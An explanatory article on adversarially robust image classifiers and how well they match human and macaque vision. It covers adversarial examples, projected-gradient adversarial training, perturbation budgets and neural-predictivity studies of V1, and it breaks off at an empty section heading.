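# Adversarially robust vision models as models of human and primate vision

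## Adversarial training and the comparison with human vision

Adversarially robust vision models are image classifiers that mostly keep their answers when someone changes an image slightly to fool them. Computer scientists developed the method for training them, called adversarial training, for security. Neuroscientists and psychologists later began studying these models because they resemble human and monkey vision more closely than ordinary classifiers do on several tests, though the resemblance fails on others.

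Most of the networks in these comparisons learn from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each network takes in a photograph as a list of numbers, usually 150,528 of them (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each), passes them through a stack of layers and returns a probability for every category. A *standard model* learns only from unaltered photographs, and a *robust model* is the same kind of network after adversarial training. Many of the comparisons use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

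### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong label of their choice, and found that the changes were nearly invisible. When they altered a set of photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had classified correctly, it labelled every one "ostrich". They named such inputs *adversarial examples*, and could make one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, so the errors were not specific to one network's weights.

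The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shift every colour value up or down by 0.007 in the network's units, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. GoogLeNet now labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees the same panda.

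Their explanation is that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Take a unit that adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and let *m* be the average size of a weight. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*. With ε = 0.007 and 150,528 inputs, that is about 1,050 times the average weight, although no single input has changed visibly. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are all equally large, the total change is typically less than three times one weight. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists several rival explanations, but experiments do show a difference between random and designed changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person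 could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Designed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

### Training against the worst case

Standard training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average loss small, where the loss *L* measures how far the output for an image *x* is from the correct label *y*. Adversarial training asks for a small loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

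$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here *D* is the distribution of labelled images, δ is the *perturbation* (a list of numbers to add to the pixels), and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the maximum size of δ. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated the problem this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and showed that it can be solved well enough in practice.

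No formula gives the worst δ, so the attacker looks for it by *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest.
3. Take a step of size η in that direction.
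4. If δ is now larger than ε, project it back to the nearest perturbation within the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta_k,\,y)\big).$$

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image *x* + δ, with the original label. The attack starts again for each new batch of images, using the current weights. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used seven rounds per image at a budget of 3, and training one ResNet-50 took them about eight days on four A100 graphics processors. The same loop, run with frozen weights for up to 2,000 rounds, also produces test images to show to people. The experimenter can move an image toward a chosen category by changing it to reduce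 the loss for that category's label.

To test whether PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from two small datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, though they acknowledge that isolated worse points could exist. Training on random noise protects a model much less than training on attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial images from a simpler one-step attack, its error on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

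Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained ResNet-50s at a range of budgets, and accuracy fell from 75.8% for the standard model to 70.4% at a budget of 1, 62.8% at 3 and 56.1% at 5. The trained networks can still be fooled, so "robust" in this literature means more robust than other networks, not immune. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and researchers estimate it with a set of strong attacks such as AutoAttack. Any error in the estimate makes it too high, because the attacks may miss perturbations that would fool the network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one of the wider networks from Salman and colleagues scores 70.5% on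 clean images and 40.0% under AutoAttack. A later transformer model scores 79.1% and 53.1%.

### How large the perturbations are

A budget needs a *norm*, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ budget allows a small change to every value, whereas an L2 budget allows either a few large changes or many tiny ones across the whole picture.

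The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 4 of its 255 brightness steps, or 1.6% of the range. Such a change is hard to notice in most photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 models at this setting on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Comparisons with human vision usually use an L2 budget of 3, with colour values running from 0 to 1. In a picture of 150,528 values, that is enough to change every value by about two brightness steps or to turn three black pixels white.

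Gaziv and colleagues give some distances for comparison with this number. The conversions in the middle column are based on the image size.

| L2 distance (0–1 scale) | Brightness steps per colour value, if spread evenly | What lies at this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Usual L2 training budget |
| 6.1 | 4 | Largest perturbation that L∞ 4/255 allows |
| 30 | 20 | Random changes up to here leave people's recognition intact |
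| 130 | 85 | Median distance between two natural images |
| 388 | 255 | All-black image to all-white image |

A robust model trained at ε = 3 has learned to keep its output stable under perturbations of up to about 2% of the typical distance between two photographs. The L∞ budget permits perturbations twice as long as the L2 budget does, but it forbids the three white pixels, which the L2 budget allows. Budgets also can't be compared directly across image sizes or pixel scales. For example, the same ε = 3 on a 0–255 scale would be 255 times smaller.

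### The ventral stream and how researchers record from it

The *ventral stream* is the chain of areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition. Signals from the eyes enter the cortex at the back of the head, in the primary visual cortex (V1), and pass forward through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A typical V1 neuron responds to an edge at a particular angle in one small patch of the scene. Neurons in later areas respond to larger regions and more complicated shapes, and many IT neurons keep their preference for an object when it moves or changes size. Deep networks also build from small, simple features to large, complex ones, which is why researchers match network layers to areas of the ventral stream.

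In macaque monkeys, researchers implant fine electrodes and count the electrical spikes that a neuron, or a small cluster of neurons, fires in a brief window after an image appears. In people, they mostly use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen levels. It measures activity in *voxels*, cubes of tissue at most a few millimetres wide that each hold a very large number of neurons, and its signal lags the brain's activity by seconds. The monkey recordings are therefore more detailed, but the human scans cover many brain areas at once.

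Readings from both instruments vary between repeats. If a monkey looks at the same photograph thirty times, a neuron's spike count will differ across trials, and even a perfect model of that neuron could not predict the variation. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a perfect model could reach. Researchers estimate it by measuring how well the responses on half of the repeated trials agree with those on the other half. If a share ρ of the variance in the averaged responses comes from the image and the rest is noise, no model's expected correlation with those averages can exceed √ρ. With ρ = 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a model with a raw correlation of 0.4 gets a corrected score of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Some papers report squared correlations, which would make the same model's corrected score 0.25, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking the scale. Behavioural tests also have a ceiling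 because people disagree about difficult images.

Scientists' understanding of biological vision, the standard against which these models are compared, is incomplete. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, cite a well-known estimate by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field that science could not yet account for 85% of what V1 does, even though V1 is among the best-studied areas of the brain.

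### Why robustness might bring models closer to people

Standard classifiers were for years among the leading models of the ventral stream by the measures just described, yet a change too small for a person to notice could make them label a panda as a gibbon. Gaziv and colleagues infer that if people are stable where the model is not, the model is at best an incomplete account of human vision. A more hopeful hypothesis, which Salman and colleagues attribute to Engstrom and others, is that a network forced to ignore what people ignore may come to rely on the same features people do. This fits the observation that a robust model's gradients look meaningful to people.

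The inference has two weaknesses. First, nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain, so the evidence for human stability comes from random changes and from perturbations that researchers optimized against standard models. Neither shows that people withstand the worst case, and images designed with robust models do change people's responses. Second, the training budget is an engineering approximation of "changes that don't matter to people", and Mądry and colleagues say the field needs richer notions of perceptual similarity. A pixel budget can require too much stability. Salman and colleagues give the example of two classes that differ in a single pixel by less than ε, which a robust model must treat as alike even if a person could tell them apart. A pixel budget can also require too little stability, because it doesn't directly constrain the model over the remaining 98% of the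 distance to the next photograph.

The answer also matters to safety researchers. In *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), OpenAI described these inputs as "optical illusions for machines" and as a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term. Mineault and colleagues worry that a system whose perception differs from ours may misread instructions when it meets something unfamiliar, because people write instructions in terms of the world as they perceive it. Salvatore and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a warm-up for alignment in general. They studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and found that the images a standard network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs of that class. Even their most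 robust networks remained far from the estimate for humans. That estimate uses only photographs from the dataset, but a person would also accept drawings and cartoons as cats, so the comparison probably overstates the gap somewhat.

"Closer to human vision" can mean at least four things. One is that a model *predicts responses*, meaning that a regression from its internal activations forecasts how neurons or voxels will react to new images. The regression can give little weight to features it doesn't need, so a model could score well even if it has many features that no primate has.

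A model *shares invariances* with people if images that it treats as the same also look the same to them, or at least look like the same kind of thing. A list of raw pixels meets this condition trivially, because only identical images have identical pixels, but it isn't a theory of vision. It also matters whether a model *shares sensitivities*, meaning that the small image changes that most affect its responses also affect a monkey's neurons or a person's judgment. The model in the panda example fails this second test, because a small change to the image alters its label while people still see a panda.

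Finally, a model may *share decisions* with people, giving the same labels, making the same mistakes and ranking similarities the same way. Experimenters can test this without looking inside either system, but agreement can therefore mislead, because the two may reach the same decision in different ways. A network that relies on the texture of fur and a person who relies on the animal's outline will agree on nearly every photograph of a cat. Their decisions will differ only on an image made to combine the outline of one animal with the fur of another.

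## What adversarial training changes inside a network

Adversarial training requires a network's output to stay stable when each colour value changes by only a couple of brightness steps. The procedure does not specify which features the network should use, but it changes them anyway. A linear classifier shows why, because its worst-case attack has an exact formula.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

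A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. Its *margin* on an example with correct label *y* is *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), which is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by *y*(*w*·δ), so the worst one within the budget leaves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*, \qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u .$$

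The quantity ‖*w*‖∗ is the *dual norm* of the weights, the largest change in the weighted sum that a perturbation of size 1 can produce. For an L∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of the panda example. For an L2 budget, the most effective perturbation lies along the weight vector, and the dual norm is that vector's Euclidean length. The worst-case perturbation reduces every example's margin by the same amount, so a large weight reduces robustness unless it adds more margin than it lets the attacker remove.

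In a simple example, a classifier separates two equally common classes using two features that are independent and normally distributed within each class. Feature A has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B has a mean of only ±0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it rarely has the wrong sign. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for A and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for B. The margin, which is positive when the classifier is correct, then has a mean of 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 and a variance of 1² × 1 + 40² × 0.0025 = 5, so the classifier is correct 98.7% of the time.

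An attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.3 can lower every margin by 0.3 × (1 + 40) = 12.3, which takes the mean margin from 5 to −7.3. If a classifier uses only feature A, the same attack lowers its margin by just 0.3.

| Weights (A, B) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an L∞ attack of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 40) | 98.7% | below 0.1% |
| (0, 1) | 97.7% | below 0.01% |
| (1, 0) | 84% | 76% |

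The attack moves B's mean from 0.1 to −0.2, so B now points to the wrong class and the best defence is to give it no weight. Under a smaller attack, B is still somewhat useful. At a budget of 0.05, the weights with the highest accuracy under attack are about (1, 21), which score 91.6% under attack and still 98.4% on clean data. Once the budget reaches 0.1, the size of B's mean, B's best weight is zero. Whether a feature keeps any weight depends on how much it differs between classes compared with ε, so B loses its weight even though it is the better predictor of the two.

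Feature B can be an average of many pixels. If 400 independent pixels each have a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, any one of them gives the right class only 54% of the time, but their average has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as B. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analyzed similar data, in which one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many faint features are each weakly correlated with it. They proved that if an attacker can move every feature by twice a faint feature's mean, any classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. More training examples don't help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data distribution itself.

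They also tested the idea on real images, with a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 0.2 reduced the sum of the absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7, and the robust classifier put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by ε. On the training digits, accuracy under attack rose from 13.7% to 76.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.1%. (The paper's figure for the robust classifier's clean accuracy on test digits is probably a misprint, because it is lower than the accuracy under attack, which is impossible for a worst-case attack.) They then trained a classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels, without adversarial images, and it was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. This is good evidence that, in this small problem, robustness comes from the choice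 of features.

### What researchers saw in deep networks

Near any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model, with its gradient in place of *w*. Adversarial training should therefore shrink the gradient wherever sensitivity hurts performance more than it helps, and the gradient can be inspected directly.

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with categories merged into a few broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. For each test image, they computed how strongly every pixel affected the loss and displayed the result as a picture, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling the values. The pictures from standard networks looked like noise, while those from robust networks traced the edges of the object.

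Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. On the reduced ImageNet, they trained at an L2 budget of 1 and allowed changes of up to 40 in the attacks, almost a third of the typical distance between two photographs. Attacks on a standard network still produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original, whereas attacks on a robust network often produced what looked like a member of another class. Changes this large are easy to see, and Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could alter what an image shows. The experiment therefore shows where a robust network's gradient leads, but provides little evidence about small perturbations.

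A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at the activations in the layer just before a network's final answer, which they called its *representation*. Their test needs two unrelated photographs, a source and a target:

1. Record the network's representation of the target.
2. Change the pixels of the source, by gradient descent, to bring its representation as close as possible to the target's.
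3. Look at the result.

When a source image was adjusted until its representation in a standard ResNet-50 nearly matched the target's, it still looked like the source, even though a person would never confuse the two images. With a robust ResNet-50, trained at an L2 budget of 3, the adjusted image resembled the target. This worked from different starting photographs and from random noise, including for targets from categories absent from the training data. Maximizing a single unit of the robust representation also produced recognizable patterns, such as stripes, while the same procedure on a standard network produced images that looked meaningless.

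Most of this evidence rests on the researchers' own visual judgment. Tsipras and colleagues had no score for how well a gradient matched an object and described the gradient work as "only exploratory". Engstrom and colleagues didn't ask outside observers to name the reconstructed images, but they did measure how close they could bring the source image's representation to the target's under a limit on pixel changes. In the standard network, a small change was enough to bring them close. In the robust network, the gap stayed wide until the allowed change was much larger than the training budget of 3. The search may have missed a closer match, but the curve shows that training against tiny perturbations affected the network's behaviour far outside the region it was trained on.

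### Robustness off the image manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers one explanation of why stability produces gradients that look like objects. Almost every possible list of 150,528 colour values looks like static, and natural photographs occupy only a thin, curved sheet, called a *manifold*, within the space of all such lists. A small change to a photograph can move it along the sheet, to another plausible photograph, or off the sheet, for example by adding speckle. The paper proposes that robust models have recognizable gradients because they become insensitive to changes off the sheet while staying sensitive to changes along it.

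The mathematical core is short. For a small random change *u*, a network's output *f* changes by about ∇*f*·*u*. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇*f*‖². If only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, it is σ²‖∇<sub>off</sub>*f*‖², where ∇<sub>off</sub>*f* is the part of the gradient that points off the sheet. The ratio

$$\frac{\text{response to off-manifold noise}}{\text{response to all noise}}=\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

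is small exactly when the gradient lies nearly along the sheet. So a model that hardly reacts to off-manifold noise must have gradients that look like differences between natural images, and the reverse holds too. This is true of any model, however it was trained, so it can't by itself explain why adversarial training has the effect.

That step needs another argument, since the perturbation budget treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the rest of the training objective favors some directions over others. All the training images lie on the sheet, and a network must stay sensitive to some changes along it to tell a cat from a dog. Sensitivity to speckle doesn't help it classify those images. Training the network to be stable in every direction therefore conflicts with classification along the sheet, but hardly at all off it. They acknowledge that they haven't proved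 this for deep networks.

Researchers tested ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to different degrees of robustness. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the direction of the image manifold at each image. The manifold is the sheet that natural images form within the space of all possible images. They then added noise of a fixed size along the manifold or off it and measured how much the network's output changed. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. With more robust training, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity barely changed. With stronger training still, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

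Instead of judging by eye, they compared each network's gradients with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. The diffusion model's correction to an image points toward more probable images, so it gives an independent estimate of what a natural change looks like. The similarity between the gradients and these corrections rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Two other methods of making networks robust, one that penalizes large gradients and one that averages over random noise, produced much the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on adversarial training. The similarity also rose with robustness on full-size ImageNet. The researchers saw the later decline on a version of ImageNet with smaller images, where they trained networks to be excessively robust.

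Srinivas and colleagues did not have people rate these gradients. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in AlexNet and tracks human ratings well elsewhere. They also used other networks to estimate both the sheet and the ideal gradient. The experiments support the claim that moderately robust networks have gradients resembling an image generator's corrections, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

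### Fine detail and spatial frequency

The manifold account covers directions that carry no information about the label, which a network can ignore without losing accuracy. Feature B in the worked example did carry information about the label, but it had only 1/400 of A's variance. A standard classifier gives such a feature a large weight because it is so consistent. In natural photographs, most of the contrast is in broad patterns of light and dark, and fine detail varies much less. If deep networks resemble the linear case, adversarial training should suppress their response to fine detail.

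Some direct evidence supports this. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, tested the reverse by amplifying the low-variance directions. They rescaled the activity in one hidden layer of a small digit classifier so that every direction had equal variance, and the network became more fragile under attack. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, added pixel noise to photographs. The first-layer activations stayed about as smooth as before in a robust AlexNet but became noisier in a standard one. Robust training gave AlexNet and GoogLeNet smoother filters on average, but it made ResNet-50's slightly rougher, so that part of the account doesn't hold for every architecture.

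Suppressing fine detail could bring networks closer to human vision if people ignored it too. Researchers describe fineness by *spatial frequency*, the number of light–dark cycles across the picture, and call a doubling of it an *octave*. V1 neurons are tuned to spatial frequency. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used critical band masking to measure which frequencies people and networks use to recognize objects. This method adds noise to images, which should impair recognition mainly when the noise is at frequencies the observer relies on.

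The researchers turned 1,100 ImageNet photographs grey, cut the contrast to 20% of the original and added noise from one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven, and the people had no time limit. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the seven results. The curve's width shows how broad a range of frequencies the observer depends on.

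The human curve was 1.00 octave wide, close to what earlier experiments had found for letters and striped patterns. Every network's curve was at least twice as wide. The narrowest was a vision transformer's, at 2.30 octaves, and the widest was that of a ResNet-50 trained adversarially at an L2 budget of 1, at 5.98. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in their adversarial training budget, from 0 to 5, more robust networks tended to have wider curves, further from the human width.

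Robust networks are more vulnerable to some kinds of noise, but the noise in this experiment is far outside the training budget, an L2 size of 3 on the 0–1 scale. If the stated strength is that of the noise after filtering, its L2 size is about 8 at the weakest level and about 62 at the strongest. Stability within the budget doesn't guarantee stability against noise this large.

The exact widths deserve some caution. The centres of the seven bands span only six octaves, so a fitted width of 5.98 shows little more than that the network was sensitive to noise in every band tested. Robust networks are also less accurate to begin with, which could explain some of the widening. If a network barely reaches 50% on the grey, low-contrast pictures, faint noise in almost any band will push it below the threshold.

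Subramanian and colleagues' result appears to conflict with an earlier finding they cite, by Li and others (2023), that robust models rely mainly on low frequencies. Li's group removed frequencies from the image instead of masking them with noise, and the two procedures are known to give different results even in people. The findings could both be right if a network gets most of its information from the coarse pattern but is still disrupted by noise at other frequencies. Neither finding puts the networks in the human band. In Subramanian's figures, human sensitivity usually peaks between 28 and 56 cycles per image, while the networks' curves centre on lower frequencies.

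Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the band of spatial frequencies a network uses might make it more robust. But among their own adversarially trained networks, those with wider bands withstood attacks better, which fits poorly with this suggestion. They say that only further experiments could establish a causal link.

### The cost in clean accuracy

In the worked example, withstanding the attack lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. Real networks also lose clean accuracy, though the amount varies. The figures below come from Tsipras and colleagues for digits and CIFAR-10, from Engstrom and colleagues for the reduced ImageNet, and from Chen and colleagues for ImageNet.

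| Images | Network | Training budget | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | small convolutional network | L2, 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | L∞, 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | L∞, 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% |
| Reduced ImageNet | ResNet-50 | L2, 3 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | L2, 3 | 56.5% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | L2, 3 | 69.8% | 43.6% |
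| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | L2, 3 | 76.1% | 57.9% |

The same ResNet-50 design at the same budget lost under 6 points of clean accuracy on a few broad groups and 18 points on the full 1,000 categories. This is likely because ImageNet requires many fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, which may depend on small, consistent features like B. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, most clearly on digits, because it acted as extra training data. Mixing unaltered images into the training didn't eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a half-and-half mixture raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.9% to 37.6%.

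Part of the loss comes from the training recipe. The ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at an L2 budget of 3 scored about five points higher than the one in the table. Larger networks and longer training have since raised scores much further. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists four robust ImageNet models that were among the best available in 2025 and 2026, all trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255. The weakest, a ResNet-101, classifies 71.0% of clean images correctly and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The strongest, the large transformer Swin-L, reaches 79.7% and 62.3%. These scores come from a sample of 1,000 images, so they could be off by two or three points.

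A robust Swin-L can now beat the standard ResNet-50 that most of the human comparisons use as their baseline, but it is also a larger model. The fair test of whether robustness still lowers accuracy is a comparison with a standard Swin-L. The robust Swin-L also still loses 17 points under attacks of the strength it was trained to resist.

Whether the lost accuracy makes a network more like human vision depends on which features it came from. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that standard networks outscore people on some benchmarks by using brittle cues that people don't respond to. Losing those cues would bring a network closer to human vision. But Srinivas and colleagues found that accuracy fell most steeply when networks stopped responding to changes along the image manifold, which turn one plausible photograph into another. People can presumably see many of those changes, so adversarial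 training that is too strong may remove distinctions that human vision keeps.

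## Predicting the responses of visual cortex

Brain recordings can test whether primates use the features that survive adversarial training. The usual measure is *neural predictivity*, which is how accurately a regression on a model's features predicts neural responses to new images. Robust models score somewhat higher than standard ones in V1. Their advantage is less consistent in later areas, where it depends on the training budget and the choice of images.

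### The regression and its score

The procedure is much the same in every laboratory:

1. Show a set of images to the animal several times each, and average every neuron's responses over the repeats.
2. Feed the same images to the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Set aside some of the images for testing, usually between a tenth and two-fifths.
4. On the remaining images, fit a weighted sum of the layer's activations to each neuron's responses.
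5. Use these weights to predict the responses to the test images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
6. Correct for noise, take the median over neurons, and repeat with other layers to find the one that predicts best.

The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Step 4 needs some constraint, because a layer can have hundreds of thousands of units while the experiment has a few thousand images at most, so countless sets of weights would fit the training responses perfectly. *Ridge regression* penalizes large weights:

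$$\hat{\beta}=\arg\min_{\beta}\;\|X\beta-y\|^2+\alpha\|\beta\|^2$$

Here *X* has a row for each image and a column for each unit, *y* holds one neuron's responses, and α sets the strength of the penalty. *Partial least squares* (PLS) instead builds a small number of combinations of units, commonly 25, that vary most closely with the neuron's responses, and fits weights only to those combinations.

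The noise correction divides the raw correlation *r* by the neuron's noise ceiling:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho}},\qquad \rho=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

*r*<sub>half</sub> is the correlation between the two halves of the repeats. The second formula, the Spearman–Brown correction, converts it into ρ, the reliability of the average of all the repeats. Suppose the halves correlate at 0.27. Then ρ is 0.54/1.27, or about 0.43, and the ceiling is about 0.65. A model whose predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.40 gets a corrected score of 0.61. If the split-half correlation had come out at 0.20 by chance, the same predictions would have scored 0.69. The correction divides every model's score on a neuron by the same number, so it can't change which model scores highest on that neuron, but it makes absolute scores from noisy data less certain than they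 look.

### The gain in V1

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) reported that the networks that best explained V1 responses also tended to be the hardest to fool with very small perturbations. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) followed this up with 40 networks and a different set of V1 recordings, from 166 neurons in two macaques shown 6,250 images. Some images were natural scenes, but most were synthetic with matching statistics. The median neuron's reliability was 0.428, about the same as in the example above.

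Of the 40 networks, 26 had no training for robustness. The other 14 included adversarially trained networks from Salman and colleagues and three ResNet-50s trained by related methods. One method, TRADES, penalizes differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed version. Another directly penalizes sensitivity to the input. The third is a form of adversarial training that requires less computation because it reuses gradients. TRADES and the third method both used an L∞ budget of 4/255.

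Kong and colleagues first compared two robust networks with standard networks of the same design: a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 3, and a ResNet-18 trained at an L∞ budget of 0.5/255, or half a brightness step. Both robust networks predicted V1 significantly better than their standard counterparts (*p* < 0.01), and the robust ResNet-50 did better on most individual neurons. Predictivity rose as they increased the L2 budget from zero and levelled off at about 0.5. A budget of 3, the usual choice in comparisons with human vision, is therefore about six times what V1 prediction requires. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost only about five points of clean accuracy at a budget of 1, so most of the accuracy lost at a budget of 3 brings no gain in V1 prediction.

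Kong and colleagues correlated V1 predictivity with robust accuracy across all 40 networks. They measured robust accuracy under very weak attacks, such as those with an L2 budget of 0.15, because larger attacks would have reduced most networks to chance. They also measured two properties that might explain the gain, a power-law exponent and a spatial-frequency score, and ran the analysis with both kinds of regression.

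| Correlation across 40 networks | PLS | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy and V1 predictivity | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Robust accuracy and spatial-frequency score | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Spatial-frequency score and V1 predictivity | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Robust accuracy and power-law exponent | 0.36 | 0.16 (not significant) |

The correlation in the first row is strong, but it mixes two groups of networks, and a gap between the groups would produce a high correlation even if robustness made no difference within either. The plateau at 0.5 suggests that something like this is happening, since a little robustness helps but more doesn't help further.

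The power-law exponent describes how a population of neurons divides its activity between coarse and fine features. Researchers record the responses to many images and find the principal components, which are independent patterns of activity. The variances of these components, listed from largest to smallest, form the *eigenspectrum*. In V1 the variance of the *n*th component falls roughly as *n*<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 1, the hundredth component has 1% of the variance of the first, and with α = 0.5 it has 10%. The later components mostly carry fine detail, so a low exponent means that a lot of the population's activity represents fine detail. Stringer and others developed a theory, using recordings from mice, that if α is below 1, a tiny change in the image can in principle change the responses without limit.

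Kong and colleagues found an exponent of at least 1 in macaque V1, as the theory requires, though they warn that 166 neurons may be too few for the estimate to have converged. The two robust networks had higher exponents than their standard counterparts in every layer, but still far below 1. Even when the researchers matched the neural data by running the networks on the monkeys' natural scenes and sampling 166 units at a time, the networks' exponents were lower than the brain's. The weak or absent correlation in the last row of the table is a problem for the idea that the exponent explains the better predictions.

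The results for spatial frequency look more promising. The researchers showed each network 1,000 striped patches, covering every combination of ten orientations, ten frequencies and ten phases, and recorded the frequency at which each unit responded most. They compared these preferences with older measurements from macaque V1 cells. The score is one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 1 means identical. Robust training raised it from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 difference is smaller than the variation between repeated samples of 150 units. Many units in both kinds of network preferred the highest frequency tested, but only 4 of the 101 macaque cells had preferences in that band. Robust networks had more units that preferred middle frequencies, around 3 cycles per degree of visual angle.

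This is compatible with Subramanian and colleagues' finding that noise at many frequencies disrupts robust networks, because the frequency a unit responds to most doesn't indicate how much noise the network can withstand. Kong and colleagues also cite work by Yin and others in which adversarial training made networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise and more sensitive to low- and middle-frequency noise.

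### V4 and images unlike photographs

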